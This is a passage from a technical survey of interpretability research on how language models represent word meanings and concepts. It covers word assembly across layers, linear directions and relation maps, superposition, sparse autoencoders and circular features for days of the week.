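Griffiths and Musolesi also froze embeddings, but to test whether a model learns semantic roles (who did what to whom) just by predicting text. They trained four small transformers on Wikipedia articles, then froze the layers and gave each model a sentence with a question such as "Who took a walk?" They trained a linear output layer to mark the answer in the sentence. For comparison, they did the same with models that had never been trained on text.

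In the main test, the researchers let the token embeddings change while the output layer learned. The pre-trained models did much better than the untrained ones, but some of the gain could have come from the embeddings adapting to the task. In a stricter test, the researchers froze every token embedding except the one for the marker between question and sentence. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the marked answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

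| Parameters outside the embeddings | Embeddings trainable: pre-trained | Untrained | Embeddings frozen: pre-trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 36.4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| 3.2 million | 39.6 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.4 |
| 18.9 million | 43.6 | 25.5 | 30.5 | 27.8 |
| 56.7 million | 44.7 | 26.1 | 31.6 | 28.0 |

Freezing the embeddings shrinks the advantage of pre-training from 12–19 points to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger models. These smaller differences are statistically significant, but those in the two smaller models are not. Most of the success in the main test therefore depended on letting the token embeddings change. The frozen-embedding test may understate the knowledge in the layers, since the model has to adapt to an unfamiliar question format through a single trainable token.

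A separate check suggests a larger role for the layers. Griffiths and Musolesi trained probes on each layer at intervals during pre-training, before any training on questions, and the probes on the token embeddings stayed about 10 points below those on the layers. Neither result shows whether a model needs learned token meanings, because the model had learned the frozen embeddings here from text, whereas Bochkov's were made from pictures.

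### How early layers assemble a word

Researchers can follow the construction more closely in words made of several tokens. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) artificially split words that Llama 2 7B normally handles as one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the vector at the last piece with every row of the embedding matrix. In the early layers, it did not match the whole word. By layer 15, the nearest row was the original word's more than 80% of the time, and 93% of the words matched in at least one layer. With typos instead of clean splits, the match rate peaked at about 40%.

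Words that take several tokens have no embedding row to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice. "Unhappiness" normally enters the model as "un", "h" and "appiness". If the vector at "appiness" stands for the whole word, the model should be able to write out all three tokens from that vector alone. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, this worked for 64% of words, although the model had never received such vectors as input in training. For 22.6% of words, it failed with vectors from every layer. Those words may have no unified representation, or they may have one that this prompt cannot bring out.

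Information about individual tokens seems to fade as the model forms a representation of the whole word. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to recover the current token and its neighbours from vectors in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the early layers, the probes could do this at most positions. But at the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", their accuracy fell rapidly for both the current token and the earlier ones.

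Feucht and colleagues took this erasure as a sign that the model had combined the tokens into one unit, and they used it to search text for such units. The search was a poor way to list a model's vocabulary. On Wikipedia articles, only 45% of the sequences it found in Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, and it missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the text. The erasure is clear on average but does not reliably identify individual words.

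Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to find which parts of the model assemble words from their pieces. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they split single-token words, but they scored each split by the cosine similarity between its vector near the end of the model and the intact word's vector. Some splits scored much higher than others. In Llama 2 7B, "po" + "or" scored 0.91 against "poor", while "err" + "or" scored only 0.48 against "error".

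"Poor" and "error" both end in the token "or", so any difference in the vector at "or" must come from the first piece of each word. When Busigin and Pinter copied the output of the second layer's attention block from the "poor" run into the "error" run, the vector at "or" moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this patch closed 53% of the gap to a normal reconstruction of the copied word. The same patch between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect, so the effect mostly reflects word assembly rather than attention in general.

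They then reversed the design, using pairs that share their first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Patching the attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, and patching the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in twelve models from eight families. The process took one to five layers in models that encode position during attention, and five to ten in older models that add a learned position vector at the start.

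Assembling a word from its pieces affects what the model writes next. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama 2 predicts continuations like "technology", as it does after the intact word. After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft", as if the "d" were the start of a new word. Kaplan and colleagues found a related effect on factual knowledge when they split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. It got 88% right, but only 41% after they removed the few feed-forward outputs that matched the country's name. When they removed the same number of outputs at random, it got 74% right.

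Researchers still disagree about what the feed-forward block does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a whole word from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter argue that it computes the word gradually, because when they scaled the block's output up from zero to its normal size, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This seems weak evidence against retrieval, since adding a growing fraction of a stored vector would also change the result smoothly. Their study also covers only words that exist as single tokens, so it doesn't show whether rarer words go through the same process.

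### A concept before the word for it

Translation lets researchers look for a concept separately from any one word. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 a short list of French words with their Chinese translations, ending with "fleur" and an opening quotation mark. The correct next token is "花". They applied the logit lens at that quotation mark in every layer and repeated this with other words and source languages.

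In the 70-billion-parameter model, the results fell into three phases:

1. In layers 1 to 40, the lens gave no sensible answer, and its probabilities were spread over nearly the whole vocabulary.
2. In layers 41 to 70, it favoured the English word, "flower".
3. In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

The same pattern appeared when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, with no other language in the prompt. This is good evidence that the layers build concepts, since the token embedding of a quotation mark contains no information about flowers.

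Wendler and colleagues favour the explanation that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words, over the explanation that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. About 90% of Llama 2's training text was English and only 0.13% Chinese, so such a bias would not be surprising. They also found that the vectors in the middle layers point mostly in directions that have little effect on the score of any token. In the last ten layers, the vectors turned towards directions that do affect token scores, just as the Chinese word became more probable than the English one.

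The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations. It can only output tokens, so even a vector that belonged to no language would show up as a word in one of them. The directions it misses might hold a language-neutral concept, but they might also hold grammar, instructions from the prompt or anything else that later layers need. Wendler and colleagues say they understand little about the structure of this space.

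Patching is a better test, and *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) applied it to the same kind of translation prompt. For each language, the study summed the probabilities of the first tokens of all words that express a concept, to track the concept and the language separately. It concluded that the models contain language-independent representations of concepts. Llama 2's training text was heavily English, so the closeness to English might be smaller in models trained on a more even mix of languages, which Wendler and colleagues suggest testing.

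The boundaries between the three phases are specific to this task and model. Griffiths and Musolesi found that semantic roles were easiest to read 92% of the way through GPT-2 Small, but 17% of the way through the smallest Pythia model. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, tracked seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and credibility, through the layers of 35 models. At each layer, Henry measured the distance between the average vectors of two contrasting sets of texts, relative to the spread within each set. This separation often rose and fell more than once, with an average of 2.2 regions per concept in each model. The count depends on how small a bump is treated as a peak, but the pattern suggests that looking for a single layer where a concept appears can be a mistake.

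### What the word store still contributes

People who think the embedding matrix stores word meanings can accept nearly all of this by saying that the layers start from those meanings and adapt them. The experiment with "ca" and "ts" even fits their view, because the layers build a vector close to the row for "cats" and so reconstruct something the matrix already holds.

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar division between the matrix and the layers. They took 25,000 different words from news articles, in ten contexts each, and clustered their vectors at every layer of seven models, including BERT and RoBERTa. They checked which clusters matched human-defined categories. Matches with WordNet's categories of meaning were most common in the embedding layer and the lowest layers, and became rarer with depth. Matches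 with categories that depend on the sentence, such as parts of speech, were most common in layers 8 to 10 of 12. The exception was ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer and changed much less with depth.

Sajjad and colleagues point out that WordNet's labels do not depend on context. If a layer correctly separates two uses of a word, it can break up a cluster that previously matched WordNet, which lowers the score even though the representation has improved. The decline in WordNet matches therefore does not mean that the upper layers lose word meanings.

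Kaplan and colleagues also showed that the embedding matrix can store meaning built by the layers. They took the vectors that Llama 2 had built for multi-token words, converted them to the format of the token embeddings and added them as new rows, with matching rows in the unembedding matrix. They then briefly trained the new rows, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the expanded model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original. Accuracy fell to 47.3% when each new row was instead the average of the vectors for the word's pieces. The layers had clearly built more than an average of the pieces, and a fixed vector could hold most of it.

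The two views are therefore compatible for common words in ordinary models. The embedding matrix supplies a rough meaning that holds across contexts, and the layers combine it with the rest of the sentence. The views conflict only in their stronger forms. The clusters in RoBERTa are evidence against Bochkov's claim that meaning is not a property of the matrix, and Bochkov's loss curves are evidence against the claim that a model needs meaning there. Neither view fully describes words like "unhappiness". They have no row in the matrix, but if Kaplan and colleagues are right about the inner lexicon, the model stores them as words in the weights of its feed-forward layers.

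## The case that concepts are directions and relations are maps between vectors

Whether a model looks up the meaning of "unhappiness" or assembles it, the meaning ends up as a vector in the residual stream. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each concept corresponds to a direction there, and that a vector's position along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The idea goes back to word2vec's analogies. Relations need more than a direction, since "capital of" has to map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo.

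### Word pairs, probes and steering vectors

Researchers have called concepts "linear" on the strength of three different findings, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set out to connect:

- Pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as king–queen and man–woman, differ by parallel vectors.
- A linear probe can measure the concept from the model's vectors.
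- Adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

Their theory covers only the last step of the model, where softmax turns the dot product of the context's final vector λ and each token's unembedding vector γ into a probability.

They define a concept as something that can vary on its own, such as gender or the choice between English and French. Two concepts are "causally separable" if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and English–French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word can't switch to both French and Russian at once.

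Suppose that all male–female word pairs do differ by parallel vectors, so that γ(queen) − γ(king) = αg, where g is the shared direction and α is a positive number. In the ratio of two softmax probabilities, the sum over the vocabulary cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid \lambda)}{P(\text{king} \mid \lambda)} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\, \lambda \cdot g$$

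The word-pair direction is therefore already a linear probe for whether the next word will be male or female. It has one advantage over a trained probe, which could pick up on French as a sign of "male" if French text were mostly about men.

Steering is harder because adding the gender direction g to the context may change the language of the predicted word as well as its gender. Adding a vector v changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" in proportion to v · g, and those of "roi" against "king" in proportion to v · h, where h is the English–French direction. A good steering vector for gender therefore makes v · g positive and v · h zero. If g = (1, 0), h = (1, 1) and both constants of proportionality are 1, adding g raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" against "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" by 1 without changing those of "roi".

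The causal inner product joins the two directions. It replaces the ordinary dot product u · v with uᵀMv, where the matrix M makes all separable concepts perpendicular. In this example,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g^\top M h = 0, \qquad M g = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the word-pair direction by M gives exactly the steering vector. Park and colleagues proved that this holds whenever there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

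Training does not determine which inner product is right, because we can multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A, which changes the angles but leaves all probabilities the same. Linear structure is more robust than angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that give the same probabilities or in none of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

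To estimate M, Park and colleagues assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept gives little information about its value on a separable one. This leaves only one number per dimension to choose. They made the simplest choice, setting M to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which is equivalent to whitening those vectors before comparing them.

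"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, including verb forms, plurals, gender, country–capital and four pairs of languages. For each word pair, it measured how well the difference between the two words' vectors aligned with the average difference for the concept's other pairs. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the pairs aligned much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

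The French–Spanish direction was derived from single words, but it also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. The male–female direction did not separate them. When the researchers added the gender steering vector after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. In a separate test, adding the gender vector did not change the odds of "King" against "king".

These results support the hypothesis in the final layer for concepts that single-token word pairs can express. Whitening is harder to defend because it weakened the match with human ratings in Kozlowski and colleagues' study.

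### Why next-word training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that parallel differences are a consequence of learning to predict the next word. Their argument uses a simplified model of language with these assumptions:

- A set of yes-or-no concepts lies behind all text.
- Each combination of values corresponds to exactly one token.
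- A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word can be "king" or "queen".
- A context affects the next word only through the concepts it fixes.

The network in this model learns a vector f for each kind of context and a vector γ for each token and has no layers or attention.

Consider the contexts that leave gender open, and suppose that the log-odds of female against male are the same number k in all of them. This is true if the concepts are independent. A network that has learned the correct odds then satisfies

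$$f \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = k = f \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})\big)$$

for every such f. Two vectors that have the same dot product with every f can differ only in a part that is perpendicular to all of them. Apart from that part, the two differences must be equal.

Constant odds are a strong assumption, and the argument so far doesn't cover contexts that fix gender. In those, the probability of one word in each pair should be zero, which softmax can approach but never reach. Training therefore keeps pushing the dot product between the context vector and the word difference further from zero. An earlier theorem about gradient descent, the standard training method, implies that the difference vector keeps growing while its direction settles on the one that separates "female" contexts from "male" contexts by the widest margin. That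 direction depends only on the contexts, which are the same for king–queen as for man–woman, so the two differences become parallel.

The proof of this second step covers one concept at a time and keeps the context vectors fixed. If the context vectors are trained too, the proof also requires all the vectors to start out perpendicular and equally long. Simulations suggest that the result does not depend on these conditions. Jiang and colleagues generated random sets of three to seven concepts that depended on one another, and the differences for each concept ended up with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97.

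In Llama 2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was more similar to the French–Spanish word-pair direction than to any of the 26 other word-pair directions, but the similarity was far lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

If the argument is right, directions come from the training task, not from the transformer's design. But it starts from yes-or-no concepts, like Korchinski and colleagues' proof about word2vec. It explains how such concepts become directions and leaves open how much of language consists of them.

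### When a relation is more than an offset

The simplest way to represent a relation is to add a constant vector, so that object = subject + b. This suits relations like male–female or singular–plural, which change one property by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged. It fails when many subjects share an object. If adding b to "Miles Davis" and to "Louis Armstrong" gives "trumpet" both times, the two musicians must have the same vector. It also fails for opposites, since adding b would have to turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot".

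A linear map plus a shift can handle both cases:

$$o = W s + b$$

Here s is the subject's vector and o is the object's. The matrix W can discard the differences between the two trumpeters and keep what they have in common. For opposites, if "hot" is at 5 and "cold" is at 1 on a temperature scale, o = −s + 6 maps each to the other, and it needs both the sign change and the added 6 to do so.

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps inside GPT-J. They took the subject's vector, s, from a middle layer, after the early layers had added information about the subject, and the object's vector, o, from the last layer. They estimated the map without training it, by running prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the" and computing the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s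 changes slightly. They averaged this table over eight examples to get W, and averaged the remainder, o − Ws, to get b. This W underestimated the size of the changes because of the model's normalisation steps, so they multiplied it by a constant.

They tested 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays or the colour of a fruit, using only facts that GPT-J already got right. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. A constant offset did worse, which confirms that many relations need the matrix. The same kind of map applied to the subject's token embedding also did badly, so the early layers must first build the subject's vector, much as they assemble words from pieces.

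No method worked well for some relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no map reproduced its answers more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the worst cases were relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and suggested that there may be too many possible answers for a single linear step. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that linear maps formed consistently in GPT-J once a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together in the training data about 2,000 times on average. Company–chief executive pairs may be too rare, although both explanations could be true.

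A map that predicts the answer could still be a coincidence. To check, Hernandez and colleagues ran the maps backwards, calculating how to change the vector for "Miles Davis" so that the map would give "guitar":

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o_{\text{guitar}} - o_{\text{trumpet}})$$

The edit used an approximate inverse of W, because W shrinks many directions almost to zero. On selected relations, this edit changed GPT-J's answer about as often as swapping in the vector of an actual guitarist did. Edits tended to work better for relations whose maps predicted the model's answers well, with a correlation of 0.84. For these relations, the evidence includes changes in what the model writes as well as information read from its vectors.

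The maps can also retrieve a fact that the model doesn't output. When a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J almost always repeats the error. On such prompts, the model's top prediction was correct 2% of the time, while the map applied to the subject's vector gave the correct answer 54% of the time.

### "Is a kind of" as a right angle

Category membership is a relation too, but "robin" has no non-animal counterpart, so there are no natural word pairs to subtract. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes that adding a vector for "animal" to the context should make all animal words more likely, without favouring some animals over others. This requires all animal words to have the same dot product with the vector, and all other words to have a dot product of zero.

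For example, let the unembedding vectors be dog = (1, 1), robin = (1, −1) and table = (0, 0). The "animal" vector is (1, 0), which has a dot product of 1 with both animals and 0 with "table". The "mammal" vector is (1, 1), which has a dot product of 2 with "dog" and 0 with the others. The "mammal" vector is therefore the "animal" vector plus (0, 1), a perpendicular vector that separates mammals from other animals. Park and colleagues proved that, after the same whitening as before, this holds for any broad category and narrower category within it that have such vectors.

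They tested 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, mainly in Gemma 2B. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and checked it against the other 30%. The held-out words generally landed near the value the theory predicts, and random words landed near zero. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also landed near zero.

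They also added the vector from "plant" to "animal". On average, this raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 and changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. But the change for individual mammal–reptile pairs varied by about 1.2 around that average, so the vector preserves the narrower distinction on average but not for every word.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers, argues that these right angles would appear anyway. Random vectors in n dimensions have cosine similarities that average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.02 for Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes the vectors further apart. The critique shows similar plots for joy and sadness, although a reader would expect these opposites to point in opposite directions. It also shows similar plots for categories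 of unrelated objects and for a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

Park replied that the emotion plot was made without an estimated vector for joy. With an estimated vector, the cosine similarity between "sadness" and the difference between "sadness" and "joy" was 0.68, far from a right angle. Park and colleagues also added two controls. In one, they paired each category with a random parent, and the right angles disappeared. In the other, they shuffled the vectors, and the right angles remained because the words of the narrower category were also in the broader one. When they drew the 70% of words separately for each category, only the real vectors were still at right angles.

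The reply addresses the objection that high dimensionality alone explains the right angles, but it does not show that the model has a special mechanism for categories. Nava and Wyart calculated the same angles for vectors built only from their model of word co-occurrence, and those were also close to 90 degrees. The right angles are probably real, but word co-occurrence alone can produce them.

A map between vectors can also represent the relation "is a kind of". Nava and Wyart cite earlier work in which a linear map predicted the vector of a broader concept from the vector of a narrower one, both in word2vec-style embeddings and inside language models.

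### No single direction for "part of"

The one failure among Park, Choe and Veitch's 27 concepts was weak evidence, because it rested on 13 word pairs that mixed several kinds of parts. In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) repeated the test with 1,742 pairs from existing datasets, such as wheel–car, and 3,249 pairs that the chat version of Llama 2 7B had generated when asked to list the parts of objects. The test compares each pair's difference with the average of the others, and they ran it on both the embedding and the unembedding matrix.

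If a single "part of" direction existed, nearly all pairs should align with it. Of the pairs from existing datasets, 69% to 73% had a positive dot product with the average, compared with about half expected for random pairs. Only 10% to 14% aligned better than the best random pair. Of the generated pairs, 80% to 81% had a positive dot product and 20% to 28% aligned better than the best random pair. Proietti and Lenci concluded that the results only partly confirmed the hypothesis.

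They then computed a separate "part of" direction for each of four classes of objects. The table gives the average dot product of each class's pairs with each direction in the chat model's unembedding matrix. Random pairs in the main test averaged 0, with a standard deviation of 1.41.

| Pairs | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
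| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

The differences between the vectors for vehicle parts and their vehicles share a direction, and so do those for bird parts and their birds, but the two directions are almost unrelated. Even the high scores may be weak evidence that the model represents "part of". The 51 vehicle pairs involve only seven vehicles, so many of the differences subtract the same vector, as wheel − car and door − car do. Those differences would align even if the model had no representation of "part of".

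When Proietti and Lenci checked the chat model's lists of parts by hand, 92.9% of the parts were correct. The model was less accurate about which thing is part of which, giving a higher probability to "The wheel is a part of the car" than to the reverse for only about three-quarters of such sentence pairs. The test therefore rules out only a constant offset between fixed token vectors as the form of this knowledge. A linear map applied in the middle layers, like those of Hernandez and colleagues, could still represent it.

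### More concepts than dimensions

A space with 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 perpendicular directions, and a language model surely handles more concepts than that. Superposition would get around this limit by letting the directions overlap a little.

The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another:

$$a = (1, 0), \quad b = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad c = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

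The dot product of any two of the vectors is −½. The network stores active features by adding their vectors, and reads one back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's vector.

| Active features | Stored vector | Reading of a | Reading of b | Reading of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

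When only a is active, the interference is −0.5 on each of the others. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero removes it. When two features are active, each reads at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports this result in small networks trained to compress and recover features. The networks kept about as many features as they had dimensions when features were often active, and packed in more when features were rarely active, sometimes in triangles like this one.

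Interference is weaker in larger spaces. With 2,048 dimensions and 100 active features in random directions, the interference on any one reading has a standard deviation of about √(100/2048), or 0.22, compared with a signal of 1. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But when concepts outnumber dimensions, they cannot all be exactly perpendicular, so the exact theorems about steering can hold only approximately.

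### Recovering the directions with a sparse autoencoder

If a model stores concepts in superposition, somebody has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this without labels. It is a small network that receives a vector x from the model, turns it into a list of feature strengths, and uses these to rebuild x:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

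ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_i$ is a learned direction of length one, and together these directions form the autoencoder's dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has dimensions. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, collect its vectors, and adjust the autoencoder to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \mu \sum_i f_i$$

The reconstruction term on the left penalises the difference between the original vector and its copy. The sparsity term on the right penalises the total strength of the active features, and μ sets the weight of this penalty.

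Training on reconstruction alone would not find the right features. In the triangle example, the vector (1, 0) equals both a and 2a + b + c, so both reconstruct it perfectly. The sparsity term is 1 for a and 4 for 2a + b + c, so training favors the explanation with a single active feature.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), although few individual neurons were as specific. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When they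 fixed this feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to security flaws in code and to flattery.

These results are the strongest evidence that directions are useful units in large models. The researchers did not choose the concepts in advance, as researchers do when they test word pairs, and changing a feature's strength often changed the output in ways that matched its label. But a dictionary with millions of entries will contain some striking ones, and examples do not show how well the method describes the model as a whole.

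### Splitting, merging and missing pieces

The features that an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 text with a dictionary of 512 features, and three with a dictionary of 4,096: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a San Francisco feature split into two in a larger dictionary and eleven in the largest. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, so it is hard to call the features the model's own units.

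Defenders reply that this is expected if concepts form a hierarchy. A small dictionary has room only for the broad category, while a larger one has room for its subdivisions, whose directions lie close together. Park and colleagues' work on hierarchy supports this, but it also suggests that an autoencoder trained to find separate features may struggle to tell "animal", "mammal" and "bird" apart. If "mammal" is "animal" plus a perpendicular part, the three vectors overlap heavily. Park and colleagues suggest looking instead for "animal" and for what distinguishes "mammal" and "bird" from it.

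The sparsity term also creates errors, because it is smaller when features that occur together are merged. Suppose "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular directions of length one, and both are active. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity term. A single "red triangle" feature pointing halfway between them adds only √2, about 1.41, which is the length of their sum. If red triangles are common enough, training will produce the merged feature, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

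A feature that seems to represent a category can also miss some of its members. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not respond to the word "short", because a feature specific to "short" encoded that information instead. As a result, one fewer feature has to be active, but the general feature has exceptions that are missing from its label.

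Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) conclude from such problems that *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first and found that many of the first one's features could be broken down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts related to science, Germany and fame.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced absorption by training nested dictionaries of increasing size and requiring each to reconstruct the vector by itself. The smaller dictionaries then had to keep the general features, though reconstruction was modestly less accurate. This makes a hierarchy easier to recover, but researchers still choose how many levels it has.

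The copy is also never exact, and the sparsity penalty causes some error even when the direction is right. For a single feature of strength 1, training minimises (1 − f)² + μf, and the best value is f = 1 − μ/2, so the feature always comes out too weak. Later designs avoid this weakening by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder of this kind with 16 million features on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). When they replaced the model's vectors with the copies, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

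One reply is that the error consists of directions the dictionary has not learned yet. This fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found partial support for this reply. A linear function of the original vector could predict about half of the error, so that half was not random noise. The rest stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, which suggests that more features of the same kind would not remove it. Some of it may come from the autoencoder itself, and some from concepts that no single direction can capture, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

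## The case that concepts are curved shapes or patterns of similarity

A direction puts every value of a concept on a line. This suits a scale with two ends, such as kind–cruel, but not the days of the week, because Sunday comes just before Monday and a line would put them at opposite ends. A line also makes it hard to detect one particular value of a quantity, such as 42, because a linear reading can't peak at that value and drop on both sides. And some philosophers hold that a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words, in which case no vector has a meaning by itself.

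### Seven days on a circle

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and place day k at

$$v_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), with about 51.4 degrees between neighbours. Moving forward one day is a rotation by that angle:

$$v_{k+1} = R\,v_k, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 & -0.78 \\ 0.78 & 0.62 \end{pmatrix}$$

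Multiplying Sunday's vector by R gives Monday's vector, (1, 0), apart from rounding. Friday is at 4 × 51.4 ≈ 205.7 degrees, and adding four days brings it to 411.4 degrees. That is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, so the answer is Tuesday, and no extra step is needed to return to the start of the week.

"The day after" is therefore a linear map, like those Hernandez and colleagues found for other relations in GPT-J, but it needs at least two dimensions. On a line, a map of the form ws + b can swap two points, as it did for "hot" and "cold", but it can't cycle through seven. Adding a constant offset b doesn't work in any number of dimensions, because seven steps must return to the start, and 7b is zero only if b is zero.

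### Circles in Mistral and Llama

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such shapes in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Any two directions span a plane, so they first had to define when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. On a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, for example, if the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8.

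Engels et al. grouped sparse-autoencoder features that point in similar directions and rebuilt the model's vectors from one group at a time. In GPT-2, they ranked 1,000 groups by how irreducible they were. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In each of these groups, the rebuilt vectors formed a circle with the days, months or years in order.

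The next question was whether models use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but scores about as well as guessing. For the other two models, the researchers fitted a probe that finds the circle in the vector at the word "Monday". They then moved the vector to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

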